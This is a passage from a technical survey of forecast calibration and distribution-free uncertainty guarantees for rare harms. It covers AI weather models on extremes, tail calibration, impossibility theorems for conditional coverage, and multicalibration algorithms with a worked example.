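Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) settle much of the dispute in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, and Zhang was also the lead author of the earlier study. They compared HRES, the physics model, with three deterministic AI models on the same forecasts, thresholds and reference data. The physics model usually scored better when they counted only the extremes that occurred, and the AI models generally scored better when they counted every case. Most of the AI models' losses came from missed extremes,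 while most of the physics model's came from false alarms, so the ranking depends on how heavily a score weights each kind of error. One of the weighted scores, a version of squared error, can penalise a false alarm three times as much as a comparable miss, so it is not neutral either.

The same study found that the differences came mainly from miscalibration and much less from a lack of information about which days would be extreme. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) is consistent with this. After the same statistical recalibration of every model, AI forecasts, particularly those of GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative about extremes in most settings. The researchers fitted the recalibration to the same data they used for scoring, so the results show what the forecasts could achieve, and the gain may not be the same on future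 records.

The choice of reference also affects this dispute. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the deterministic comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. For the same forecasts of the same heat records, the typical error against ERA5 was 2.27 degrees for HRES and 1.42 for GraphCast. Against HRES-fc0, it was 0.87 degrees for HRES and 1.40 for GraphCast. The heat ranking also reversed when they selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, keeping those where both models predicted a record. For wind, HRES had the smaller error on observed records against both references, although this comparison again selects by outcome.

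Zhang and colleagues were right that deterministic AI forecasts, taken at face value, contain too few extremes. Anyone who treats a world model's average prediction as what will happen would underestimate rare harm in the same way. The claim of a structural limit has much weaker support, though Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule one out.

### Tail calibration

Fixed thresholds also allow a direct definition of calibration for extremes. Let $F$ be the forecast distribution for an outcome $Y$, such as tomorrow's wind speed, and let $t$ be a high threshold. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* divides the requirement into two parts. One concerns *occurrence*: the threshold should be exceeded as often as the forecasts say on average,

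$$P(Y > t) = E[1 - F(t)].$$

This is the condition that an occurrence ratio of 1 satisfies. The other part concerns *severity*, meaning how far the outcome goes beyond the threshold when it does exceed it. The part of the forecast above $t$ has its own distribution,

$$F_t(y) = \frac{F(y) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)}, \quad y > t,$$

and among the cases with $Y > t$, the values $F_t(Y)$ should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, if the forecasts say that a gale above 25 metres per second has a 30% chance of staying below 27, about 30% of such gales should do so. The formal definition requires both conditions to hold in the limit as $t$ approaches the highest possible outcome. In practice, forecasters check a few high thresholds.

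The severity part selects cases by their outcome, but it avoids the forecaster's dilemma because it compares them only with the part of the forecast above the threshold, so an ideal forecast passes. Neither the severity part nor the occurrence part is enough on its own. If a forecast halved the probability of every wind speed above the threshold, $F_t$ would stay the same and the severity part would miss the error. The occurrence part would miss errors in forecasts that predict the right number of gales but misjudge their strength.

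Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee all this, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. The most common check on a forecast distribution tests whether $F(Y)$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it is, prediction intervals contain the outcome as often as they should. In an example adapted from the tail calibration paper, the wind speed is equally likely to take any value from 10 to 20 metres per second. A forecaster tosses a coin each day and spreads the forecast probability evenly over 0 to 20 after heads, or over 10 to 30 after tails. The outcome always falls in the upper half of the first distribution and in the lower half of the second, so $F(Y)$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 overall.

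The true probability of a wind above 19 is 10%. The forecaster gives 5% after heads and 55% after tails, which averages 30%, three times the true probability. Winds above 20 never happen, but the forecaster gives them an average probability of 25%.

A stronger condition rules this out by requiring that outcomes follow each forecast distribution whenever the forecaster issues it. Forecasts that meet this condition are calibrated in the tail as well. It is the distributional version of marginal calibration as defined above, but it is hard to test for whole distributions, and forecasters usually settle for the weaker check.

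Tail calibration also shares a weakness with marginal calibration, because both average over states. A forecaster who issues the same long-run distribution every day has perfect tail calibration, just as a constant forecast of 1.8% was perfectly calibrated for skids. The paper therefore extends the definition to require tail calibration given some chosen information. The test groups cases into regimes by that information and checks occurrence and severity in each, which leaves fewer extremes for each check.

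The paper's own example uses 81,548 day-ahead rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. The researchers corrected the European Centre's ensemble in two ways, one assuming a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value distribution, which is designed for extremes. Both versions looked well calibrated overall, and the logistic version's average score was about 1% better. But its tail was too light, so it was badly miscalibrated for heavy rain. The extreme value version did much better at the highest threshold, 15 millimetres, though formal tests still found some faults with it at lower thresholds.

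A better score would not have solved the problem. The paper cites a proof that for any proper scoring rule (one that gives the true distribution the best average score), a forecast with the wrong tail behaviour can score arbitrarily close to the best possible. The paper also extends this proof to combinations of several rules. Scores can show which of two forecasts did better on the data, but not that either forecast has the right tail.

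### Training for the tail

If average scores barely reflect the tail, training on them leaves calibration there partly to chance. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) show this in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, using forecasts of wind speed three days ahead at 124 UK stations. They trained the same neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The networks had nearly equal overall scores and calibration. But for winds above 12.5 metres per second, which make up about 2.5% of the training data, some were reasonably calibrated and others were severely miscalibrated. A developer who picked the network with the best overall score would have had little idea how well calibrated it was for these winds.

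The researchers then changed the training objective to the usual score plus a penalty for tail miscalibration, which combines occurrence and severity in one number. In a simple EMOS model, this reduced tail miscalibration by 65% on new data but increased overall miscalibration by 187%. The improvement in the tail was still larger in absolute terms, because the model was well calibrated overall to begin with. The average score also became about 5% worse.

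For the network just described, the penalty reduced average tail miscalibration by only 2%. Giving extra weight to high winds in the score reduced it by 49%, with almost no loss of performance elsewhere. For a more flexible generative network, the penalty reduced it by 57% and the extra weight by 49%. Both methods also made results in the tail vary less between training runs.

The trade-off exists because the models cannot represent the true distribution exactly. If they could, the true distribution would minimise both the usual score and the penalty. When a model is imperfect, the training objective determines where its errors fall. This study used a fairly moderate threshold because higher ones would have left too few cases to train on.

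### Collision risk in a simulated corridor

Robotics has far fewer such measurements, and researchers seldom check a planner's estimated risks against what happens. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* reports one such check in a physics simulation, where a small wheeled robot travelled 36 metres along a corridor while pedestrians passed it and crossed its path. At each time step, the planner estimated the probability of a collision at the next step. The study compared these estimates with how often the robot came within 0.8 metres of a person, which counted as a collision.

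They deliberately distorted two inputs, the robot's uncertainty about its own position and its uncertainty about the pedestrians' movements. "Overconfident" means that the stated uncertainty was too small, and "underconfident" that it was too large. With three levels of crowding, this made 12 settings, each with at least 100 runs. The results for the most crowded corridor were:

| Prediction of pedestrians | Robot's own position | Average stated risk | Observed collision rate | Runs that reached the goal |
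|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 0.09% | 4.82% | 88% |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 0.04% | 5.31% | 47% |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 1.59% | 4.06% | 95% |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 0.76% | 4.83% | 67% |

The stated risk was too low in all 12 settings, by factors ranging from about two to over 100. The true gap may be larger, because the averages cover only the runs in which the robot reached its goal.

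Adding uncertainty did not reliably make the robot safer. When the researchers exaggerated only the uncertainty about pedestrians, the robot slowed down and usually succeeded. When they also exaggerated the uncertainty about the robot's position, the stated risk halved, the robot sped up, and many more runs failed. This is the probability dilution described earlier, and it could undermine any guarantee that relies on widening a model's uncertainty to compensate for its unreliability.

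The earlier studies of motion planners compared collisions with the permitted limit and found that robots collided much less often than the limit allowed. This study compared collisions with the risk the planner estimated, so its results need not contradict the earlier ones. The constraint here limited the probability of a collision to 5% at each step, and the observed rate was below 5% in 11 of the 12 settings, even though the planner's estimates of the risk were much too low.

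## Why can calibration not be guaranteed at every single state?

A model might happen to have full conditional calibration, meaning that it predicts the true probability at every state. But no method can guarantee this from data alone if states vary continuously, as speeds, distances and light levels do, because the same state almost never occurs twice.

Suppose a log contains 10,000 approaches to icy junctions, 3,000 of which ended in a skid. Two kinds of world could have produced it. In the first, every approach carries a 30% risk. In the second, 30% of states always lead to a skid and the other 70% never do, with no pattern in which states are which. If no state appears twice, both worlds produce any given log with the same probability, so no analysis of the log can distinguish the two worlds. Yet a model that predicts 30% everywhere is exactly right in the first world and wrong by 30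 or 70 percentage points at every state in the second.

Repeated visits to the same state would show which of the two worlds we are in, because two visits end differently 42% of the time in the first world ($2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7$) and never in the second.

### The theorem for yes-or-no harms

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, turned this intuition into a theorem. She did not ask for the exact probability, only for a confidence interval $\hat C(x)$ that a method computes from $n$ records and that satisfies

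$$P\{p^*(X) \in \hat C(X)\} \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every distribution of the data.}$$

Statisticians call such a guarantee *distribution-free*. It holds only on average over new states $X$, so the interval may be wrong at some of them. But Barber proved that if every state has probability zero, the interval must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

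To build the second icy world, we draw a long list of $M$ states from the real world and choose once for each, at random with its true probability, whether harm follows. The new world consists only of these states, all equally likely, and each always has its chosen outcome, so its true probability of harm is 0 or 1. Since the method has to work in every world, its interval must contain that 0 or 1 with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Records from the list differ from real-world records only if some state comes up twice, which happens with probability at most $n^2/M$. We can make this probability as small as we like by lengthening the list, so the interval must also contain the outcome, 0 or 1, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ in the real world.

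An interval that usually has to reach 0 or 1 cannot be short. If the true risk is the same value $t \le 1/2$ at every state, Barber's lower limit on the average length is

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2t} \ \text{ if } \alpha < t, \qquad \frac{t}{2\alpha} \ \text{ if } t \le \alpha < \tfrac12 .$$

At 95% confidence and a true risk of 30%, the average interval length is at least 0.92, out of a possible 1. More records do not lower this minimum, because $n$ does not appear in the formula. Barber also gave a method whose intervals approach the minimum length as the data grow, provided some algorithm can learn the true probabilities, so this minimum cannot be raised.

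The limit is lower for rare harms. With a true risk of 0.2%, it is 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is still ten times the risk. It is this low only because the guarantee allows the interval to fail at 5% of states, 25 times the share that end in harm. If the interval may fail at only 0.1% of states, the limit rises to 75 points.

### The theorem for prediction intervals

Similar results apply when the outcome is a number, such as a car's stopping distance, and the model gives a prediction interval for it. *Coverage* is the probability that the interval contains the outcome. Marginal coverage averages over all states,

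$$P\{Y \in \hat C(X)\} \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

while conditional coverage has to hold at each one:

$$P\{Y \in \hat C(X) \mid X = x\} \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x.$$

"Almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. Marginal coverage is easy to guarantee for any distribution. The standard method, *conformal prediction*, measures a model's errors on held-out cases and makes the interval wide enough to contain the true outcome in the required share of those cases.

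Marginal coverage can leave rare states without protection, as *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) shows with a simple example. Let the state and the outcome be independent, each with a standard normal distribution. Because the state carries no information about the outcome, the sensible 90% interval is ±1.64 at every state. However, the smallest region of the plane that contains 90% of all cases is a disc of radius 2.15. Slicing the disc at each state gives intervals with 97% coverage at a state of 0, 56% at a state of 2, and none beyond 2.15, where the disc ends. The rarest 3% of states therefore have no coverage, even though average coverage is exactly 90%.

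Lei and Wasserman proved that no method can usefully guarantee conditional coverage, and *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a version with a short proof. If a method has conditional coverage of $1-\alpha$ for every distribution, then at almost every state that has zero probability on its own, its interval is infinitely long with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so its expected length is infinite.

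Suppose a method guarantees 95% coverage at every state, but in some set of states it gives an interval shorter than 100 metres at least 6% of the time.

1. Take a part of this set so small that it holds only one in a billion cases. A log of 10,000 records then has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing any state from it.
2. Change the world only inside this small part, so that the outcome there is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,000 kilometres.
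3. The method's data almost never show the change, so inside the small part it still gives an interval shorter than 100 metres about 6% of the time.
4. Such an interval contains the new outcome at most once in 10,000 times. The method therefore misses about 6% of outcomes there, which breaks its guarantee of at most 5%.

If the outcome must lie in a known range, the same argument shows that the interval must cover at least 95% of that range on average. For a yes-or-no harm, Vovk showed that the prediction must include each answer at least 95% of the time, so it usually includes both "harm" and "no harm". *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same impossibility result differently, by showing that conditional coverage is equivalent to marginal coverage over a different class of distributions.

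### Coverage in every large set of states

A natural compromise is to guarantee coverage for every set of states above a certain size, instead of for every single state. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) studies the requirement that coverage be at least $1-\alpha$ in every set of states with a probability mass of at least $\delta$. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\delta = 10\%$, for example, coverage would have to be at least 95% in every set of states that makes up at least 10% of cases.

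There is a simple way to achieve this: guarantee marginal coverage with an error rate of $\alpha\delta$ in place of $\alpha$. For any set $S$ with a mass of at least $\delta$,

$$\alpha\delta \;\ge\; P\{\text{miss}\} \;\ge\; P\{\text{miss and } X \in S\} \;=\; P\{X \in S\}\,P\{\text{miss} \mid X \in S\} \;\ge\; \delta\,P\{\text{miss} \mid X \in S\}.$$

Dividing by $\delta$ gives an error rate of at most $\alpha$ inside $S$. The same arithmetic bounded the harm rate in a regime by $v/\mu$.

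The method is crude, since it widens the interval everywhere to protect against the worst possible set. Unfortunately, nothing does much better. Let $L(1-a)$ be the shortest average length that someone who knew the true distribution could achieve with marginal coverage of $1-a$. Barber and colleagues proved that if no single state has positive probability, any method that meets the requirement for every distribution has an expected length of at least

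$$\min_{0 \le c \le 1} \; \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\; L(1 - c\,\alpha\delta).$$

Setting $c = 1$ gives $L(1-\alpha\delta)$, the length that the crude method needs. Smaller values of $c$ correspond to using an even wider interval but occasionally giving an empty one at random. The fraction in front is never below $1-\alpha$, so with $\alpha$ at 5%, the random empty intervals can reduce the average length by at most 5%.

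The proof uses another finite list of states with fixed outcomes. In the world made from this list, each state has only one outcome, so the 10% of cases whose outcomes are most extreme for their states form a set of states. The interval must therefore contain 95% of even these outcomes. Missing 5% of this tenth means missing 0.5% of all cases, which gives the figure of 99.5% coverage. In the real world, the most extreme cases do not form a set of states, because the same state could also have had an ordinary outcome. Requiring coverage on every set of states therefore also requires it on cases selected by their outcome, the kind of selection behind the forecaster's dilemma.

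The table shows the penalty for $\alpha = 5\%$ when errors are normally distributed. The last column gives the fewest held-out cases with which conformal prediction can produce a finite interval.

| Smallest protected mass $\delta$ | Marginal coverage needed | Half-width in standard deviations | Held-out cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (marginal coverage only) | 95% | 1.96 | 19 |
| 50% | 97.5% | 2.24 | 39 |
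| 10% | 99.5% | 2.81 | 199 |
| 1% | 99.95% | 3.48 | 1,999 |
| 0.1% | 99.995% | 4.06 | 19,999 |

At $\delta = 10\%$ the interval is 43% wider, which may be acceptable for some uses. But the normal distribution is a favourable case because its tails are light. If the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common choice for heavy tails, the half-width at $\delta = 10\%$ more than doubles, from 3.2 to 7.5 units.

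The requirement can be almost worthless for rare yes-or-no harms. If 0.2% of approaches to crossings end in a collision, a model that always predicts "no collision" is wrong in 0.2% of cases. In any set that holds a tenth of all cases, it is wrong at most 2% of the time. It therefore has at least 98% coverage in every such set and meets the requirement, even though its predictions give no information about which approaches will end in a collision.

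### Guarantees for most states

Another compromise is to guarantee good coverage at most states without specifying which ones, and marginal coverage already implies a guarantee of this kind. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, used Markov's inequality to show that if marginal coverage is at least $1-\alpha$, then a share of at least $1-\delta$ of states, weighted by how often they occur, has coverage of at least $1 - \alpha/\delta$. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\delta$ at 10%, at least 90% of states have coverage of 50% or more. The bound weakens as $\delta$ shrinks, and when $\delta$ equals $\alpha$ it guarantees only that coverage is at least zero, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems.

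The promise is stronger if coverage varies little between states. Colombo's second bound replaces $1-\alpha/\delta$ with

$$1 - \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{V(1-\delta)}{\delta}},$$

where $V$ is the variance of coverage across states. He estimated variances of 0.007 to 0.015 for several conformal methods on four datasets. A variance of 0.01 would raise the figure of 50% to 65%. Estimating $V$ requires an estimate of coverage at each state, however, and the bound based on data assumes a known limit on the error of that estimate. Nothing in the data can supply such a limit without further assumptions. Colombo's own estimate averages over a few neighbouring cases. With eight neighbours and 95% coverage, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.006, so the true variation could be much smaller than his figures.

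Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, developed a middle course between marginal and conditional coverage. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the interval misses the outcome at state $x$. They considered the condition

$$\big(E[\,m(X)^k\,]\big)^{1/k} \le \alpha .$$

For $k = 1$, the condition is marginal coverage. As $k$ grows, large values of $m(x)$ count for more, and in the limit the condition requires $m(x) \le \alpha$ at almost every state. The share of states with a miss rate of at least $\epsilon$ is at most $(\alpha/\epsilon)^k$. If $\alpha$ is 10%, the share with a miss rate of 20% or more is at most a half for $k = 1$, a quarter for $k = 2$ and an eighth for $k = 3$.

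The two icy worlds looked the same because the data contain only one outcome per state. This also makes $k = 2$ difficult, because the square of $m(x)$ is the probability that two independent outcomes from the same state would both fall outside the interval. Lee and Ren note that earlier work achieved the condition for data with repeated outcomes. A simulator that can restart from the same state would provide repeated outcomes, but they would show what happens in the simulator, not on the road.

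Lee and Ren therefore replaced single states with neighbourhoods. Their method draws neighbourhoods at random, assigns two held-out cases to each, and counts how often both cases lie in the neighbourhood and fall outside their intervals. It then widens the intervals until such double misses make up a small enough share of the pairs that lie in their neighbourhoods. The guarantee is exact for finite samples and any distribution, but it applies to a miss rate whose scale the method has to estimate from data. The method controlled this rate in simulations and on a dataset of abalone. Where standard conformal intervals already had even coverage, the method's intervals were about as wide.

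The guarantee still covers only most neighbourhoods, and the dangerous ones may be among the exceptions. Small neighbourhoods also need a lot of data, because a pair of cases counts only if both fall inside the neighbourhood. If each neighbourhood contains 10% of the probability mass, one pair in 100 counts, and at 1%, one in 10,000 does. With $\alpha$ at 10% and $k = 2$, the method needs at least about 100 such pairs to give a finite interval. That requires roughly 20,000 held-out cases for 10% neighbourhoods and two million for 1% neighbourhoods.

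### What the theorems do not rule out

The theorems apply only to methods that must work for every distribution. *CHOIR* (2026), a study of predicting injuries in car crashes, uses Barber's argument to prove a limit on what such methods can certify about the best possible size of a prediction. It notes that informative results are still possible for distributions other than the one in its proof. Anyone willing to make assumptions about the distribution, or to accept a weaker guarantee, can avoid these limits in several ways.

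**Discrete states.** Vovk notes that if a state has positive probability, a method can wait until it has occurred many times and use only those cases. A board game with a few thousand positions has such states. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, found that with $M$ equally likely states and $n$ records, confidence intervals for the true probability can become short only if $M$ is well below $n^2$. Their length then shrinks in proportion to $M^{1/4}/n^{1/2}$. With a million states and 10,000 records, over 99% of the states never appear in the data, but about 50 pairs of records share a state. Lee and Barber's method uses these repeats to estimate the average error of a guessed set of probabilities, and widens its intervals accordingly.

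Most combinations of features are very rare, so the number of states that matter may be much smaller than the number of possible ones. But Lee and Barber reach this smaller number by leaving out a chosen share of the rarest states, which may well include the dangerous ones. They also show that knowing exactly how often each state occurs does not reduce the limit, so a huge driving log without recorded outcomes would not help.

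If risk varies smoothly, so that nearby states have similar risks, a method can learn about one state from its neighbours, and the second icy world becomes impossible. Lei and Wasserman constructed intervals whose conditional coverage becomes correct as the data grow, if the distribution is smooth enough. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026) proves finite-sample guarantees for a method that gives nearby cases more weight, assuming, among other things, that the probability density of the outcomes has upper and lower limits.

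Exploiting smoothness takes a lot of data when a state has many features. If the risk changes at a limited rate and the state has $d$ features, Barber gives an error that shrinks like $n^{-1/(2+d)}$ for a nearest-neighbour method with $n$ data points. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data with two features and 4,096 times as much with ten. Lee and Barber point out that no method can achieve the same rate without knowing the degree of smoothness beforehand. The smoothness assumption is also least plausible where safety matters most, because the risk can jump, for example at the edge of a patch of ice.

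Known physics can link distant states through a formula with a few unknown numbers. On a level road, the stopping distance of a car with locked wheels is roughly $v^2/(2 f g)$, where $v$ is its speed, $f$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. If $f$ is the same everywhere, each measured stop provides information about all the others. Barber notes that the error of a correct model of this kind typically shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is now the number of unknown coefficients, so halving the error takes only four times as much data. Vovk mentions useful intervals with conditional coverage for linear models with normal errors. These guarantees depend on the formula being correct, and one that assumes constant friction would fail on ice.

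The remaining option is to require coverage, or calibration, only in regimes chosen beforehand. This requires no assumptions about how risk varies between states. Lei and Wasserman showed that coverage is achievable in every cell of a fixed partition, because each cell has positive probability and so collects repeated observations.

Barber and colleagues asked how rich the family can be, measuring richness by VC dimension, the largest number of states from which the family can pick out every subset. For regimes defined by a threshold on a weighted sum of 20 sensor readings, the VC dimension is 21. If the family can pick out every subset of almost any $2n+2$ states, the lower limit on interval length is the same as when the family contains all sets, at least for methods that must also work when the records are exchangeable but not independent. If the VC dimension is well below $\delta n/\log^2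 n$, useful intervals are possible. With a million held-out cases and $\delta = 1\%$, $\delta n/\log^2 n$ is about 52.

This restriction mainly gives up protection against recognisable dangers that nobody included in the family of regimes. It loses little when the harmful states cannot be recognised. In both icy worlds, about 30% of approaches end in a skid in any regime that contains many states and was chosen without knowledge of the outcomes. A model that predicts 30% is therefore calibrated in all these regimes, and a controller that cannot recognise the harmful states would skid equally often in either world. Multicalibration applies this restriction to probabilities, and some conformal methods apply it to prediction intervals.

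## What does multicalibration promise, and how is it achieved?

Multicalibration requires marginal calibration inside every regime of a family chosen in advance. For a family $\mathcal{G}$, the exact condition is

$$E[Y \mid p(X) = v,\ X \in G] = v \quad \text{for every } G \in \mathcal{G} \text{ and every value } v \text{ that the model uses in } G.$$

Regimes may overlap, so an approach to a junction on a wet night belongs to both the "wet" and "night" regimes. If the family includes the regime of all states, multicalibration also requires marginal calibration.

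With multicalibration, the certified risk in a safety guarantee no longer depends on one particular mix of states. It stays correct when a policy spends more time in some regimes and less in others, as long as the states it meets within each regime and level set resemble those in the data. Calibration in the regime "wet night", for example, would have ruled out the delivery service's misleading proof of 1% risk. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) treats the general case, in which the frequencies of individual states can change. How well the guarantee carries over then depends on how closely the functions used for calibration can reproduce that change.

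### From checking rules to fairness

Forecasting theory had a similar idea much earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain each day, and a *checking rule* selects some of the days using only what was known beforehand, such as every day that follows a wet one. The forecaster passes if the forecasts on the selected days match how often it rained on them. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) describes a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra, who extended earlier work by Foster and Vohra. The theorem states that for any countable list of such rules, some forecasting strategy passes all of them in the long run.

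Hébert-Johnson and colleagues wanted a method that works from a limited sample and applies to new cases. They were studying fairness, so their regimes were groups of people, such as loan applicants. Their family contains every sufficiently large group that a simple computation can pick out, such as the people who share any given combination of four attributes. This protects the qualified applicants in their lending example, even if nobody lists them as a separate group.

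They preferred this to a rival criterion called balance, which compares predictions among people who turned out to have the same outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both cities. But on the days that stayed dry, the forecast chance of rain was 80% in A and 20% in B, which violates balance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues see nothing wrong with these forecasts, because nobody could have picked out the dry days in advance.

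*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) lists similar conditions as tests for controllers that plan ahead using a forecast. Some tests require the average forecast error to be zero in each operating regime, and others in each range of forecast values. A third kind measures only errors that would change the value of a plan.

### Why correct averages are not enough

A weaker condition, *multiaccuracy*, requires only that the average prediction equal the average outcome in every regime:

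$$E[p(X) \mid X \in G] = E[Y \mid X \in G] \quad \text{for every } G \in \mathcal{G}.$$

Suppose approaches to junctions come in four kinds, and the family has three regimes: "all", "night" and "wet". The true harm rate is 2% over all approaches, 5% at night and 4.4% on wet roads.

| Kind of approach | Share of cases | True harm rate | Multiaccurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 60% | 1% | 0.45% |
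| Day, wet | 20% | 2% | 3.65% |
| Night, dry | 15% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Night, wet | 5% | 14% | 7.4% |

The model in the last column is the least-squares fit that starts from 0.45% and adds 3.75 points at night and 3.2 points on a wet road. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, note that a fit of this kind is always multiaccurate. Its average predictions are correct in all three regimes, but on wet nights it predicts about half the true risk. A worse multiaccurate model predicts 0%, 5%, 6% and 2%, in the order of the table. Its averages are also correct, but it predicts a lower risk on wet nights than on dry ones.

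Multicalibration amounts to multiaccuracy on smaller sets, namely the parts of each regime that share a stated probability. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* connects the two through a family of conditions

$$E\big[\mathbf{1}\{X \in G\}\; w(p(X))\,(Y - p(X))\big] \approx 0,$$

where $w$ is a weight that depends on the stated probability. With $w = 1$ only, the condition is multiaccuracy. If $w$ may also pick out any narrow range of stated probabilities, it is multicalibration.

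Intermediate levels use powers of $p(X)$ as weights. Even the lowest of these, which adds $w = p(X)$, prevents a kind of overconfidence. Suppose the true risk is 2% everywhere in a regime, but a model predicts 0% for half the cases and 4% for the other half. The model is multiaccurate there because its average prediction is correct. Weighting by $p(X)$ reveals the error because it counts only the cases at 4%, where the risk is overstated. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a model that passes this extra check approximately satisfies $E[p(X)^2 \mid X \in G] \le E[p^*(X)^2 \mid X \in G]$. Since the averages also match, the predicted risks within a regime cannot vary more than the true ones. The check needs less data than full multicalibration, but it does not guarantee that each predicted probability is right.

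### The algorithm

The method of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues finds errors and corrects them one at a time. It can start from any model, including a constant.

1. Group the model's probabilities into narrow intervals, so that each level set holds many cases.
2. In every regime, compare the stated probability in each level set with the observed frequency. Skip combinations with too few cases.
3. If a gap exceeds the tolerance, add it to the stated probability of those cases and no others.
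4. Return to step 2, and stop when no gap exceeds the tolerance.

The process eventually ends, even though correcting one regime can create an error in another that overlaps it. The proof uses the average squared difference between the stated and true probabilities, $E[(p(X) - p^*(X))^2]$.

Let $Q$ be the set of cases to correct, $m$ its mass, $v$ the stated probability there and $g$ the gap. Since outcomes match true probabilities on average, $p^*(X) - v$ averages $g$ over $Q$. Changing $v$ to $v + g$ therefore reduces the squared distance by

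$$m\,E\big[(p^*(X) - v)^2 - (p^*(X) - v - g)^2 \mid X \in Q\big] = m\,(2g \cdot g - g^2) = m\,g^2 .$$

So each shift lowers the squared distance by the mass times the square of the gap. The squared distance starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so if every shift involves a mass of at least $m_0$ and a gap larger than $\tau$, there can be at most $1/(m_0\tau^2)$ shifts. This is why the algorithm has to skip very small combinations.

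The proof uses the true probabilities, but the algorithm requires only an estimate of the gap, computed from observed outcomes. Shifting by an estimate $\hat g$ reduces the squared distance by $m\,(g^2 - (g - \hat g)^2)$, so the shift helps whenever the estimate's error is smaller than the gap. An estimate that is off by half the gap still achieves three quarters of the reduction that the exact gap would give.

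Each shift changes the level sets, and so changes which gaps the algorithm estimates next. If it keeps estimating new gaps from the same data, it can start to fit chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by estimating the gaps with a method from data privacy that reveals little about any single case.

The width of the intervals in step 1 matters for rare harms. With intervals one percentage point wide, stated risks of 0.1% and 0.9% would fall into the same level set, so the method could not check them separately. Narrower intervals near zero avoid this but leave fewer cases in each. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes the repeated rounding of predictions as one reason these methods are hard to use in practice.

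### A worked run

We return to the four kinds of approach, with a tolerance of 1 point and an initial model that predicts 2% everywhere. This model is marginally calibrated. At each step, the algorithm corrects the gap with the largest $m g^2$, because that correction lowers the squared distance most.

| Kind of approach | True harm rate | Start | After shift 1 | After shift 2 | After shift 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
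| Day, dry (60%) | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Day, wet (20%) | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Night, dry (15%) | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Night, wet (5%) | 14% | 2% | 5% | 14% | 14% |
| Squared distance from the truth, in squared points | | 7.8 | 6.0 | 1.95 | 0.6 |

**Shift 1.** At the start, the gap is 3 points at night and 2.4 points on wet roads. Correcting the night gap reduces the squared distance more (0.20 × 9 = 1.8, against 0.25 × 5.76 = 1.44), so the algorithm raises all night cases to 5%. This makes the prediction wrong for dry nights, where 2% was correct.

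**Shift 2.** Only night cases now have a stated probability of 5%, so the wet cases at 5% are exactly the wet nights. Their harm rate is 14%, 9 points above the stated probability, so the algorithm raises the stated probability for wet nights to 14%.

**Shift 3.** The only cases still predicted at 5% are the dry nights, whose harm rate is 2%. The algorithm lowers their prediction to 2%, which undoes the mistake in shift 1.

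After that, 95% of all cases have a stated risk of 2% and an actual rate of about 1.4%. The gap of 0.6 points is within the tolerance. Among those cases, the ones at night and the ones on wet roads each have a rate of exactly 2%, so the run ends. The general bound would have allowed up to 156 shifts from this starting point.

The algorithm found the dangerous intersection even though nobody had named "wet night" as a regime. It would have reached the same final model if it had corrected "wet" first. Ye and Li show more generally that the final model can be calibrated on a much richer set of functions than the developers chose to check, because each correction creates new level sets to combine with the regimes.

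This doesn't always happen. Suppose the harm rates were 2.5% on dry days, 0.5% on wet days, zero on dry nights and 8% on wet nights. The average would then be 2% over all approaches, 2% at night and 2% on wet roads. The constant model would pass every check, and the algorithm would stop at once, leaving the risk on wet nights understated by a factor of four. The rates would cancel this exactly only by coincidence, but with a tolerance they only need to cancel roughly. The sure way to protect an intersection is to include it in the family.

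The finished model is a short list of instructions: start at 2%, change to 5% at night, change any wet case at 5% to 14%, then change any case still at 5% to 2%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use this structure to bound the model's size. The bound grows with the number of shifts and the difficulty of recognising a regime, but not with the number of regimes or the complexity of the true probabilities.

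### The swap form

The usual definition of multicalibration error picks one regime and adds up its errors over all the level sets. A stronger version lets the critic pick a different regime for each level set. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) writes the two errors in a form that shows the difference. If $B_G(v)$ is the mass times the gap for regime $G$ at stated probability $v$, they are

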